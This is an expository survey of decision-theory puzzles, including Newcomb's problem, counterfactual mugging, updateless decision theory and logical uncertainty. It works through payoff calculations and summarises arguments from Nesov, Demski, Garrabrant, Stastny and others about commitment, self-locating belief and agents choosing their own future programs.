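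Both rules favour one box with the usual sums, but they can disagree. Suppose that box A holds $400,000. Before the prediction, a policy of taking one box is worth $750,000 and a policy of taking both is worth $250,000 + $400,000 = $650,000. A causal agent would then calculate the advantage of taking only B as follows:

Thirding: 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000 = $66,667

Halfing: 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $400,000 = −$50,000

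Thirding, unlike halfing, gives the verdict that the agent would have wanted to commit to. This is because the agent makes the choice one and a half times on average, so the figure under thirding is always two-thirds of the *ex ante* advantage in this problem.

Cooper and colleagues generalise this to other agents or predictors whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy, which may include randomising. A causal agent can accept a policy if it has no causal reason to depart from it while expecting to follow it everywhere else. Suppose each dependence could be reproduced by sampling the agent's choice a fixed number of times and responding to the results. This is possible exactly when the dependence is a polynomial with non-negative coefficients. They prove that CDT with thirding then accepts exactly the policies whose *ex ante* value wouldn't start to rise if the agent shifted a little probability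 towards any act. The best policy always meets this condition.

Other policies can meet it too. In one of their examples, Dorothea faces a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories, wakes twice to make the choice, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates at each waking with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

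Dorothea can model this as if Theodora ran three simulations of her at each waking and followed the majority five times in six. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so she gives herself a 6/7 chance of being simulated. CDT accepts three policies:

| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Theodora's chance at each waking | Dorothea's *ex ante* value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
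| about 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 0.81 | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best available and the middle one is the worst. If Dorothea could commit beforehand, she would choose to cooperate 88 percent of the time. Beliefs about simulation make that policy acceptable to a causal agent, but they don't make the agent prefer it to the other two.

Cooper and colleagues extend the result beyond simple sampling. If the dependence is merely continuous, they can approximate it with a series of simulation models, and acceptable policies in those models approach the best ones. If it is differentiable, a more general rule for self-locating belief makes every *ex ante* optimal policy acceptable without modeling simulations. All their methods require continuity. A predictor who fills the box only for agents with no chance of taking the $1,000 responds discontinuously, since the smallest chance makes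 her leave it empty. They show that, in some discontinuous problems, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief will always reconcile CDT with the best policy. The results also require the different choices to be independent once the policies are fixed.

It is less clear that an agent should think it might be a prediction when nobody is simulating it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent could identify with anything that is sure to act as it does, whether or not that thing is a simulation. Neal instead ties the belief to the predictor's method, arguing that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating a participant's thoughts. If consciousness depends on how a mind functions and not on what it is made of, the simulated person would be conscious and couldn't tell that it was simulated. CDT then recommends taking one box, though it still recommends taking both if the predictor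 only looks for statistical patterns.

Neal's restriction is more plausible. A table of ages and grades has no thoughts, so a participant has no reason to wonder whether he is in it. The restriction also limits when self-locating belief can replace commitment. A causal agent that may be a simulation doesn't need a commitment, even if the real predictor finished her work long ago. But if the predictor consulted the agent's DNA without simulating anything, self-locating belief doesn't help, and the agent's commitments still come too late.

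### A learner that chooses whole policies

A reinforcement learner, a program that learns from rewards, normally treats its surroundings as fixed and estimates the value of each action. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built one that compares whole policies instead. Where it has no basis for assigning probabilities, it judges each policy by the worst case it considers possible. In their version of Newcomb's problem, it is given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it has nothing to learn and doesn't need the worst-case rule.

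The transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box may hold $10. The agent's policy is a probability *p* of taking only the opaque box. A predictor of accuracy α reads the policy and predicts one box with probability *p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The expected reward is therefore

10 × [*p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − *p*)

Switching from always taking both boxes to always taking one changes this by 10(2α − 1) − 1, which is positive if α is above 0.55. At α = 0.55, 2α − 1 equals one-tenth, the ratio of the small sum to the large one, as in Sjölander's condition. The program chose the best policy both above and below this threshold.

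Aryal and colleagues contrast their agent with one that follows CDT and takes both boxes. But in their program, the agent selects its policy before the predictor reads it. A causal agent that could choose a policy at that stage would make the same choice as their agent, because its policy would affect the prediction. The two would differ if the predictor had worked from an old copy of the code. Their agent would still calculate as though the prediction varied with its policy and leave the $1 behind, while a causal agent would treat the prediction as fixed and take both boxes.

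## Counterfactual mugging: paying for an outcome that did not happen

An agent who leaves $1,000 in a transparent box usually gets a million dollars, and one who hands $1,000 to the driver in the city has usually had her life saved. In the problem that Nesov set out in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), the agent who pays gets nothing. Omega, a predictor that is always right and always honest, tells her that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay on tails. She will never meet Omega again.

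| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss | Value once she knows it is tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under CDT, she should refuse, because paying can't cause anything she wants. She should also refuse under EDT, because although paying would be evidence that Omega would have rewarded her on heads, she already knows the coin landed tails. An updateless agent ranks the two policies by their value before the toss, so it pays.

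The *ex ante* case for paying holds even if the predictor is imperfect. If Omega predicts payers and refusers correctly with the same probability *p*, the expected gain from a policy of paying rather than refusing is $5,000 × (2*p* − 1) − $50. This is $4,850 at 99 percent accuracy and positive whenever accuracy exceeds 50.5 percent.

Nesov describes a device for someone who knows about the game in advance. She signs a contract with a third party under which she loses $1,000 if Omega asks for $100 and she refuses. If the coin lands tails, she then pays $100 to avoid losing $1,000, as CDT and EDT both recommend. Before the toss, a follower of either theory would pay up to $4,950 for this contract. Once Omega has told her the coin landed tails, the same contract would just commit her to losing $100, and she would pay up to $100 to avoid it. The contract's value depends on what she knows as well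 as on when the coin is tossed. If the coin has landed but she hasn't heard the result, and Omega hasn't yet made its prediction, the contract is still worth $4,950 to her.

Suppose that a hundred payers and a hundred refusers each play once. About fifty payers win $10,000 and the rest lose $100, while the refusers win and lose nothing. The payers are much richer on average, but among the people whom Omega asks for money, every refuser ends up $100 better off than every payer. Refusers who reached the cash machine were also better off than the payers there, but only one in a hundred refusers got that far, whereas here Omega asks about half of them. Gauthier's revised view, which excused an agent from carrying out a failed threat, also excuses her from paying, since on tails she would end up worse off than if she had never adopted the plan.

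*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a card game that has the same structure but no Omega. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If her card is low, she would like to show it and lose nothing. But Bob understands how she reasons. If she shows every low card, he will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever her card is high, or 50 cents a game on average. If she never shows a card, Bob can only say 50 percent, and she loses 25 cents every time. So when her card is low, she has to give up 25 cents to save 75 cents in the case where it would have been high. Before the deal, she would gladly make a visible commitment to hide every card.

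The card game makes counterfactual mugging look less exotic, because anyone who wants to keep secrets must sometimes stay silent when the truth would be harmless. Unlike Nesov's agent, who plays once, most people with secrets face the same audience many times, so their silence also protects them in future.

### A game nobody foresaw

Nesov adds that the agent has never heard of the game until Omega asks for the money. This rules out the contract. The hitchhiker could wait to arrange his deposit until the driver pulled up, because the driver hadn't yet decided. Nesov's agent learns the rules and the result of the coin toss at the same time, so by the time she has a reason to want a contract, it can no longer help her. To have one ready, she would have had to think of Omega, the coin and the terms of the offer on her own.

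An agent who thinks of Omega in advance must also judge how likely she is to meet Omega rather than someone who rewards refusal. A reader of Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. Suppose the agent expects to meet exactly one of them and assigns probability *p* to No-mega. Committing to pay Omega is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950, and committing to refuse is worth *p* × $10,000. She should commit to paying only if *p* is below about 33 percent, so Omega has to be roughly twice as likely as No-mega.

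Nesov replied that one should commit to paying only in exactly the situation he described. This doesn't help, because No-mega rewards people for what they would do in exactly that situation. Another reader pointed out that once Omega has appeared, No-mega is still almost certainly imaginary. An updateful agent can use this fact, but she refuses to pay Omega anyway. An updateless agent's policy affects whether she gets No-mega's money even in worlds where Omega never appears, and she has to weigh those worlds as she would have before meeting either predictor. At that point she had hardly any evidence about which kind of predictor was more common.

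Perhaps a disposition she already has could take the place of a commitment device. One of Nesov's readers compared the payment to repaying a friend. A lottery company comes to her house with its last two $100 tickets, one of which will win $10,000. She is out, so her friend Bob buys one for her. It loses, and Bob asks her for his $100. Some readers thought she should repay him, but others pointed out that she has ordinary reasons to do so, because she values the friendship and wants Bob to do the same for her another time. She has no friendship with Omega and will get no second offer. Unlike a gambler who owes a debt, she never agreed to the bet, and Omega has done nothing for her.

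A habit she formed with friends and bookmakers might still extend to Omega if she happened to learn it loosely enough, for instance as a habit of honouring any bet she would have accepted. But an unfamiliar request for money is likely to make her stop and think, and if she then reasons as CDT or EDT recommends, she keeps the $100.

Another commenter argued that she should want to be the sort of person who pays, because if the coin had landed heads and Omega had told her she had missed the prize, she would wish she had been that sort of person. The commenter concluded that anyone who wants to be that sort of person should pay when asked. This is the precommitment argument again, and causal decision theorists can give the same reply as in the hitchhiker's case.

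An updateless agent needs no commitment device, but it still depends on foresight because it follows the plan it would have chosen given its earlier beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant object that updateless decision theory "only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations". Real agents come to think of possibilities they had never considered, and an agent can't use beliefs that leave out a possibility to rank policies for dealing with it.

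In Nesov's game, the agent has to construct an earlier point of view that she never occupied. This is easy, because she already understands coins, money and prediction, and can work out that she would have given heads a probability of one half. It is harder when the news changes her whole picture of the world. A commitment device doesn't help in that case, since nobody could have written its terms.

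### Who gets the benefit

Demski (2018), in *Two Types of Updatelessness*, divides problems by who gains when an agent chooses updatelessly. In "all-upside" problems, the deciding agent gains. The example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction. If it then treats the prediction as settled, it takes both boxes, and a predictor who knows this leaves box B empty. An agent that takes only box B without consulting the prediction finds a million dollars in it. In "mixed-upside" problems such as counterfactual mugging, the gains go to other possible selves that the deciding agent no longer believes exist.

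A reader objected that the gains go to other possible selves in both kinds of problem, and said the difference is that in Agent Simulates Predictor, choosing differently can rule out the situation the agent is in, whereas Omega will ask for $100 on tails whatever the agent is disposed to do. Demski accepted this. By the same test, Parfit's hitchhiker faces an all-upside problem if the driver never makes mistakes, because a man who would refuse to pay never reaches the cash machine. The failed threat is a mixed-upside problem, because the agent has to carry out the threat exactly when it has done him no good.

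Demski adds that an all-upside commitment is a definite improvement and a mixed-upside one is a gamble. With an infallible driver, the hitchhiker who binds himself loses $1,000 instead of $1,000,000, and he doesn't need to estimate any probabilities to see that this is better. With Omega, if the chance of heads is *h*, binding oneself gains

*h* × $10,000 − (1 − *h*) × $100

which is positive only if *h* is more than 1 in 101. A fair coin clears that threshold easily, but the agent needs some probability for heads, and by the time she has to pay, the one she has is zero.

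A commitment is easier to justify when it always leaves the agent better off. Once in the city, a bound hitchhiker can see that he is better off than he would have been without the deposit. A bound agent who meets Omega on tails is $100 worse off and can say only that her contract was a good bet. Defenders of CDT and EDT can accept this, since it is reasonable to honour a good bet after losing it. It is harder to explain why an agent who never made the bet should pay when the coin lands tails.

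Demski thinks decision theories could be built that choose updatelessly only in all-upside problems, and suggests that the two kinds of problem may need different mechanisms. One commenter saw no point in studying such theories, arguing that no agent that can rewrite itself would keep a theory that refuses to pay in a counterfactual mugging. If the agent expected a mugging tomorrow, it would accept an offer to rewrite itself today so that it pays. This seems right about muggings that an agent can expect, but it gives an agent already facing one no reason to pay.

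### Four reasons to pay

In *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, Stastny (2023) asks why someone who doesn't already follow updateless decision theory (UDT) might act as if she did. The answers differ most for an agent who is "born into" the problem, meaning she never had a chance to commit before it began.

One reason to pay is an earlier general commitment. An agent that follows some theory X can commit to act, in every later problem, as it would have wanted to commit to act if it had known about that problem. Stastny calls the result Son of X. This covers games the agent has never heard of, as long as it made the commitment before the game began, but it gives no reason to pay to an agent that was created after that point.

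The choice of X also matters if Omega made its prediction before the agent committed itself. Son of CDT then refuses to pay because the commitment came too late to causally affect the prediction, as with an early prediction in Newcomb's problem, but Son of EDT can still pay.

The agent might instead care about what happens in the other branch. She may think the world where the coin landed heads exists, or she may have preferences about worlds that don't exist. Paying is then evidence that she receives the $10,000 there, so EDT recommends paying without any commitment. At these stakes, she only needs to value a dollar in the other branch at more than a cent. This reason works for an agent born into the problem if she gives enough credence to a world where she was born into the other branch. Ordinary CDT still doesn't recommend paying, because her payment has no causal effect on that world.

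An agent might pay because she wants her counterpart in another branch to have the money. Nesov tries to exclude this motive by stipulating that the coin lands the same way in almost every branch of a quantum multiverse, and that the agent doesn't care about the few branches where it lands differently. The stipulation is reasonable, because an agent with this motive is spending $100 on something she values, like a hitchhiker who pays because he hates to betray his rescuer.

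A further possibility is that she is part of Omega's prediction. Suppose that Omega predicts by simulating the request, and does so only when the coin lands heads. Either way, exactly one version of her hears the request: the real one after tails, or the simulated one after heads. If she thinks these equally likely and wants money for the real agent, CDT values paying at

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

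This equals the *ex ante* value, and she gets it without a commitment. The argument extends what Cooper and colleagues say about Newcomb's problem. It is the only one of Stastny's four reasons that could persuade a CDT agent born into the problem.

Stastny lists several complications. Omega would be lying to the simulated agent about the coin, which breaks the assumption that it is always honest. A rough simulation that saves computation might not behave as the complex agent does. Omega could also simulate a version of the agent with different aims. If the real agent wants paperclips and the simulated one wants staplers, neither has a causal reason to help the other.

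Finally, she might reject updateful theories altogether, because CDT takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and EDT pays the researcher who writes to the trading agent about a scandal. Stastny finds it more persuasive to object that updateful agents need a rule for self-locating beliefs, and that such rules can lead them to accept combinations of bets that are sure to lose.

DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, discusses an example of this. On Sunday, scientists toss a fair coin and offer Beauty a bet that wins $15.20 on heads and loses $14.90 on tails. They wake her once if the coin landed heads and twice if it landed tails, and she can't tell the awakenings apart. Each time, they offer a second bet that loses $19.90 on heads and wins $5.10 on tails. (DiGiovanni leaves the small change as a variable, which is ten cents here.) The first bet is worth 15 cents on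 average, so she takes it. When she wakes, thirding gives heads a probability of 1/3. Under EDT, accepting now is evidence that she accepts at every awakening, so she values the second bet at

1/3 × (−$19.90) + 2/3 × $10.20 = $0.17

She accepts that too, and loses $4.70 whichever way the coin landed.

DiGiovanni doesn't think this sure loss refutes either EDT or thirding. If Beauty can commit on Sunday, she will commit to turning down the second bet. If she wakes uncommitted, the second bet is good by her current beliefs, and accepting it isn't a mistake even though the two bets together guarantee a loss. DiGiovanni makes the same distinction in counterfactual mugging. An agent who can commit to paying should do so, but one who finds herself in the problem without having committed should refuse, because the world in which the coin landed the other way "simply doesn't exist". DiGiovanni grants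 that this won't persuade someone whose basic principle is that choices should be best *ex ante*.

Such a person has a reason to pay even if she was born into the problem, but only because she has given up CDT and EDT. A defender of those theories who relies on commitment devices can't appeal to that reason. She also has to decide which prior to use, which Stastny regards as an open problem.

### The same coin every week

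In a case from Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Omega comes back a week after the agent has paid and asks for another $100 based on the same coin toss. It will ask every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought her $10,000 in each week for which it predicted she would pay.

Demski assumes that the agent can afford the payments and values every dollar equally. Each week's bargain is then as good *ex ante* as the first, so an updateless agent never stops paying, and neither does an agent who bound herself before the toss to pay whenever Omega asked. After 100 weeks she has lost $10,000 and received nothing, although the expected value of those weeks before the toss was 100 × $4,950 = $495,000. Her losses never average out because Omega tossed the coin only once. With a new toss every week, she would almost certainly be several hundred thousand dollars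 richer by now.

Demski suspects that many people who would pay once would feel foolish by the hundredth week. The argument for the hundredth payment is the same as the argument for the first, so the feeling doesn't show that they should stop. But for the same reason, someone who thinks the hundredth payment is wasted on a world that never existed has to explain why the first one wasn't.

Demski sees a deeper problem in that UDT can prevent an agent from learning. Suppose that an agent's prior gave a 50 percent chance to a world of lizards who richly reward updateful policies. She turns out to live on Earth, but if the lizards' reward is large enough, she will refuse to pay Omega forever for the sake of a world she knows she isn't in. To avoid this, Demski considers a requirement called Eventual Learning, under which the agent ranks policies by beliefs that lag behind her evidence but eventually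 incorporate every observation. She pays Omega for some time, then accepts that the coin landed tails and stops. Demski doesn't firmly endorse the requirement, but uses it to argue for an "open-minded" form of updatelessness.

Under Eventual Learning, the agent again has a reason to want a commitment device. If she will predictably stop paying after ten weeks, Omega would bring her money for only ten weeks on heads, and the arrangement is worth $49,500 before the toss. If she cares about the first 100 weeks, she would pay up to $445,500 for a device that kept her paying for the other 90. Demski has an imaginary critic raise a general form of this objection, that any agent that updates has an incentive to rewrite itself so that it doesn't. Demski answers that nobody had proved UDT is free of such incentives, and that an agent with a broad, ignorant prior would probably want to rewrite itself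 too. Demski's later paper *Understanding Trust* sketches basic results, for several versions of UDT, on when agents preserve their own way of deciding.

Demski also suggests treating the two branches as parties to a bargain, in which neither has to make unlimited sacrifices for the other. Suppose Omega will come five times and the agent starts with $500. Nash bargaining, a standard solution, then selects the policy that maximizes the product of the two branches' final wealth.

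| Times she pays | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

She pays twice and then refuses. Demski admits that the tails branch gains nothing from this bargain and would need some larger agreement to make joining worthwhile. The same answer follows without bargaining if the agent values money by its logarithm, meaning each extra dollar matters less the more she has, because with a fair coin the policy with the highest product also has the highest expected logarithm of wealth. An ordinary updateless agent with those preferences would pay twice, and an updateful one who knew about the five visits before the toss would buy a device binding her to do the same.

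## Counterfactual mugging on a digit of pi: facts the agent could compute

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaces the coin toss, whose result nobody can work out by reasoning, with a digit of pi, which the agent could compute. Omega tells the agent that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay if the digit was even.

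Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that computation alone could settle. An agent that hasn't computed the digit may think odd and even equally likely. For that agent, a commitment to pay, made before Omega's prediction, is worth $4,950, as it was with the coin. But an ordinary computer can find the digit in a fraction of a second, and if the agent computes it before committing and finds an 8, the same commitment would just lose it $100. With a coin, the opportunity to commit lasts until somebody reports the result, but here the agent can end it by doing the computation itself.

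*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* separates the two stages by giving them to two programs. An AI has to write a program P that will meet Omega in its place, and the AI will receive P's winnings. The bet is on the millionth digit of pi, which P will have time to compute but the AI does not. The AI only has to decide whether P should pay if asked, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that bets on digits as it would on coins therefore writes a P that pays. But by the time P has to pay, it can prove that the digit is even, so the outcome of the bet is as certain to P as 2 + 2 = 4.

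### Why the agent can't simply ignore the digit

To be updateless about the coin, an agent only has to leave Omega's announcement of the result out of its calculation. This doesn't work for a digit of pi. To compare paying with refusing, the agent needs the probability that the digit is even, and calculating that probability thoroughly means calculating the digit. An agent that reasons long enough about the best policy will therefore give "even" a probability of 1 and value the policy of paying at −$100.

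Standard probability theory doesn't help, because it requires certainty about every logical truth from the start. *Logical Induction* (2016) proposes a weaker standard for reasoners with limited time, roughly that no efficient betting strategy can exploit their beliefs. The paper's algorithm meets this standard and gives the agent beliefs about mathematics that improve as it computes, but it is too slow to be practical. An updateless agent could use its beliefs from some early stage as its prior, but it would have to decide which stage.

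### What Omega has to imagine

When a coin lands heads, Omega can ask what the agent would have done on tails. The same question is harder to ask about a digit of pi, because if the digit is odd, there is no possible world in which it is even. Nesov's answer is that Omega edits the agent's program. A subroutine in the program computes the digit and returns whether it is odd. Omega replaces that result with the opposite one, runs the rest of the program and checks whether the agent pays.

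The 10,001st digit of pi is 5. One of Nesov's readers objected that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if that digit were even, just as there is none to what it would do if the number 1 were even. The answer depends on how Omega does its editing, and an agent that knew the method would rewrite itself to produce the profitable answer. The reader accepted that this difficulty disappears if Omega only asks what the agent would do on being *told* that the digit is even, because Omega can run the agent's program on that input.

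*Doubts about Updatelessness* develops the objection for agents that can compute the digit in many ways. For example, two agents might both know that a digit is odd. When Omega predicts what they will do, it edits every calculation it recognises so that the digit comes out even. One agent relies on calculations that Omega doesn't recognise, so its edited version still believes the digit is odd. It infers that it is inside Omega's prediction and pays, at no real cost. The other agent's edited version believes the altered result and refuses. Omega then gives $10,000 to the first agent and nothing to the second, though they differ only in how they do arithmetic. The essay concludes that such problems have more to do with controlling the predictor's computation than with caring about impossible worlds.

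This seems right for agents that already know the digit. The case is simpler for an agent that binds itself before calculating. It will pay no matter what digit its subroutine returns, so Omega should get the same answer from almost any way of editing the program.

An agent might also calculate the digit first and bind itself only if the digit is odd, when it would never have to pay. If Omega's editing holds the decision to bind fixed, this plan is worth 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000, which is $50 more than binding in ignorance. But Omega may reason that if the digit had been even, the agent would have found that out and left itself unbound. The plan is then worth nothing, which is $4,950 less than binding in ignorance.

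*Doubts about Updatelessness* generalizes this into a recommendation that the agent learn everything the predictor will hold fixed before choosing a policy. In its example, Omega gives the agent $2 if a hidden bit is 1, provided the agent would have paid $1 if it were 0. The agent can first look at a second bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches the hidden bit three times in four.

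Pay without looking: 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50

Look, and pay only if the second bit is 1: 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625

Looking at the second bit gains the agent 12.5 cents if Omega keeps that bit the same when it imagines a different hidden bit. If Omega changes both, the agent should choose its policy before looking. With two bits, we can specify which case applies, but it is much less clear which other facts about arithmetic should stay the same when Omega imagines a different digit of pi.

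### A weak agent chooses a stronger agent's program

Scott Garrabrant, Demski's co-author on *Embedded Agency*, suggested limiting how much an agent may compute before it chooses its policy. The agent can't be ignorant of every computation, because it is itself a computation, but its designer can limit it to a small amount, such as one second of computing time. The agent can use anything it works out in that second to choose its policy. Garrabrant treats the results of longer computations as further observations, which the policy can respond to but which can't affect the choice of policy.

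Such a policy pairs each possible result with an act. A single program can implement it by computing the results and then acting on them. So when the weak agent chooses a policy, it is choosing the program it will run once it has more computing power. In Nesov's game, it might choose a program that computes the digit, uses it freely for other purposes, and pays Omega if the digit is even.

An agent that nobody designed to be updateless may still be able to rewrite itself and gain computing power over time. While it is weak, it too chooses the program it will run when it is stronger. If it follows some decision theory X, the agent it would turn itself into is called Son of X. Garrabrant concludes that when computing power grows, updatelessness about computation and Son of X are the same thing. This conclusion does not specify X, and a weak causal agent may choose a different program from a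 weak evidential one.

If Garrabrant is right, an updateless theory doesn't make commitment unnecessary for logical facts, because the theory is itself an early commitment. Garrabrant saw this as a drawback. Predicting what Son of X will do requires predicting what X would turn itself into and then how that less familiar agent would behave. Garrabrant also found Son of X unmotivated, since anyone with good reasons to like it would probably have given it its own name.

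The AI researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether this is a problem. Rewriting itself is just one more decision that X makes, so we should trust it if we trust X's other decisions. If we don't trust those, we are in trouble anyway.

Christiano's reply answers the complaint about motivation well, because whatever justifies X's other choices also justifies this one. It is less convincing about choices made by a weak agent. In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, Garrabrant points out that an agent facing a coin hands control to a simple policy it understands, while an agent facing logical facts must hand control to a more powerful agent that it doesn't understand. X might be reliable about most things but still choose its successor badly, just as someone who invests well on her own can choose badly when hiring a fund manager whose methods she doesn't understand.

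In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport prove that an updateless agent that picks its whole policy in one calculation never strictly prefers to modify itself, if its success depends only on its outward behaviour. They find this theorem unsatisfying because the later agent has nothing left to decide, and no powerful agent could feasibly settle every response at once. They want results in which the early agent trusts a later one whose decisions it can't predict. They also prove a theorem for agents that choose one response at a time, but only by assuming that the separate choices coordinate well, which is much of what the early agent needed to know.

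### How long to think first

Wei Dai, who had proposed a similar scheme in 2011, saw a difficulty in setting the budget. If the early agent has too little time, its beliefs about mathematics may be so poor that it makes a terrible choice, but if it has too much, it learns the facts it was supposed to be ignorant of when choosing and loses the benefit of committing.

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* turns the scheme into a procedure. The agent runs a logical inductor, a reasoner that meets the standard of *Logical Induction*, for a short time and uses its beliefs to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for longer and follows the policy in using the improved beliefs. With suitable settings, the agent learns to pay Omega whenever the digit is too hard to compute in the first stage. Demski denies that this is quite the same as Son of X, because the policies that do well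 are mostly short rules, such as "take the act with the highest expected value", which the agent does the reasoning for in the second stage. Demski also calls the procedure a "dirty trick" and offers no principled way to set the length of the first stage.

In a discussion under *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski asks what happens if the bet is on whether a large number is prime. Any agent knows some shortcuts for testing primes, and it isn't obvious how many the agent should use before committing. As an invented example, suppose Omega picks a random 100-digit number. It asks for $100 if the number isn't prime, and gives $10,000 if the number is prime and the agent would have paid had it not been. In this case, the number isn't prime.

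| What the agent has worked out | Chance that the number is prime | Value of binding itself to pay |
|---|---|---|
| nothing, so it treats both cases as equally likely | 1 in 2 | $4,950 |
| how common primes of this length are | about 1 in 230 | −$56 |
| also that the number is odd | about 1 in 115 | −$12 |
| also that 3 doesn't divide it | about 1 in 77 | $32 |
| also that some larger number divides it | 0 | −$100 |

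The advice changes three times as the agent learns more. The $4,950 in the first row depends on the agent not knowing a basic fact about primes, and few people would want to be bound by it. The last row gives the updateful answer. The agent could defend stopping at any of the rows in between, but those rows give different advice about whether it should bind itself.

One way out is to ask how Omega chose its question. Nesov notes that if the position of the digit is random, choosing it plays the same role as tossing a coin. In a discussion with Demski, a reader pointed out that nobody should pay an Omega that searches for complicated falsehoods to ask about, however uncertain they feel about each one. Demski agreed, but thinks that if Omega's method picks truths and falsehoods equally often, an agent might reasonably pay even over an obvious contradiction, as part of a policy that does well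 on average. The agent then needs to know how Omega chooses questions, which is an empirical matter, and no longer has to pretend to be ignorant of arithmetic. This doesn't help if Omega appears only once and its method is unknown.

Another commenter doubted that a weak agent could recognise when it should commit. An agent too weak to prove what the digit is would also be too weak to prove that the digit is hard to compute, so it couldn't rule out that it or Omega could find the digit with a little more thought. Demski replied that the agent could still guess from experience that certain problems are hard, much as people rely on codes that nobody has proved unbreakable. The commenter accepted that this might work. An agent with reasonable guesses about difficulty can bind itself without a proof, but it will sometimes do so over a fact it could have computed with another second's thought.

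*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* recommends that the agents people build stop updating much later, and not before they are smarter and know more than we do. This would avoid most of the foolish commitments, but the agent would give up any bargain that depends on not knowing what its makers know.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

Computing the digit in Nesov's game at least saves the agent $100. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can work out the prediction, the agent's extra computing power makes it poorer.

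The predictor is too slow to simulate the agent in detail, so it relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and of how much the agent can compute. The agent is fast enough to run the predictor's calculation, and does so before choosing. Once it knows the prediction, it takes both boxes, as an updateful agent does when the boxes are transparent. The predictor can foresee this without a simulation, so it leaves box B empty and the agent gets $1,000. A slower evidential agent that couldn't work out the prediction would take only box B and get $1,000,000.

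The philosopher Gary Drescher presented this as a problem for updateless decision theory itself. The prediction is a logical fact that the agent discovers while ranking its policies. The agent hasn't seen what is in the box, so it has no observation to disregard. In the transparent Newcomb problem, an updateless agent could leave the $1,000 behind because it set aside what it saw. Here the agent can't set aside the prediction in the same way once its ranking depends on it.

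Demski's two-stage procedure handles the case if the first stage is short enough. The agent chooses a policy before it has computed the prediction, while taking only box B still looks like a way to get the box filled. The predictor can follow that short calculation and responds to the resulting policy. The agent can then compute the prediction without harm, because its policy doesn't use it. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95 percent confident that the agent will leave the $1,000, the agent can add nearly $50 to its average winnings by taking both boxes almost 5 percent of the time.

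In a related example of Demski's, even the shortest first stage may be too long. A creator examines a program's code and runs it only if it predicts that the program will plant flowers. Planting is bad for the program, but less bad than never existing. Once the program knows that it is running, planting no longer benefits it, so it has to choose its policy before it knows that it exists. If its designer gives it sense data or axioms about itself from the start, it can infer its existence at once, and even an early choice would come too late.

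### Soto's map of commitments

Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on these problems, points out that the digit may be useful elsewhere, for instance if a quiz show host asks for it, so an agent expecting Omega should not necessarily avoid learning it. An agent that foresaw both situations could commit to paying Omega and still use the digit on the show. But agents usually can't foresee where a piece of information will help or hurt them, so they have to choose in general terms what to ignore.

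In Soto's formal description of these choices, an agent updates on a piece of information if its acts depend on that information. This is broader than the usual meaning. Someone who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is rain is updating on the forecast, even if she chose that policy in advance. An updateless commitment is then a commitment not to let one's acts depend on certain information.

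Suppose that there are only three pieces: *p*, whether a distant digit of pi is even; *q*, whether a certain large number is prime; and *r*, what a rival's program will do. The agent can commit to ignoring any subset of {*p*, *q*, *r*}, which gives eight possibilities:

- ignore nothing, which leaves the agent completely updateful
- ignore one piece: {*p*}, {*q*} or {*r*}
- ignore two pieces: {*p*, *q*}, {*p*, *r*} or {*q*, *r*}
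- ignore all three, which leaves it completely updateless.

One commitment is more updateful than another if the set of facts it rules out is contained in the other's. Ignoring *p* is more updateful than ignoring both *p* and *q*. Ignoring *p* and ignoring *q* can't be ranked against each other, because each leaves the agent free to use a fact that the other rules out. The commitments therefore form a lattice, with no single scale from updateful to updateless. Dai's question of how long to think covers only part of the choice, because two agents that think for equally long may learn different things.

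Real agents face infinitely many facts, and an infinite list has more subsets than there are finite programs. A commitment has to be a program the agent can run, so most subsets of the facts have no corresponding commitment. The agent can still name a few facts to ignore, name a few to use, or write a rule that sorts facts as they arrive.

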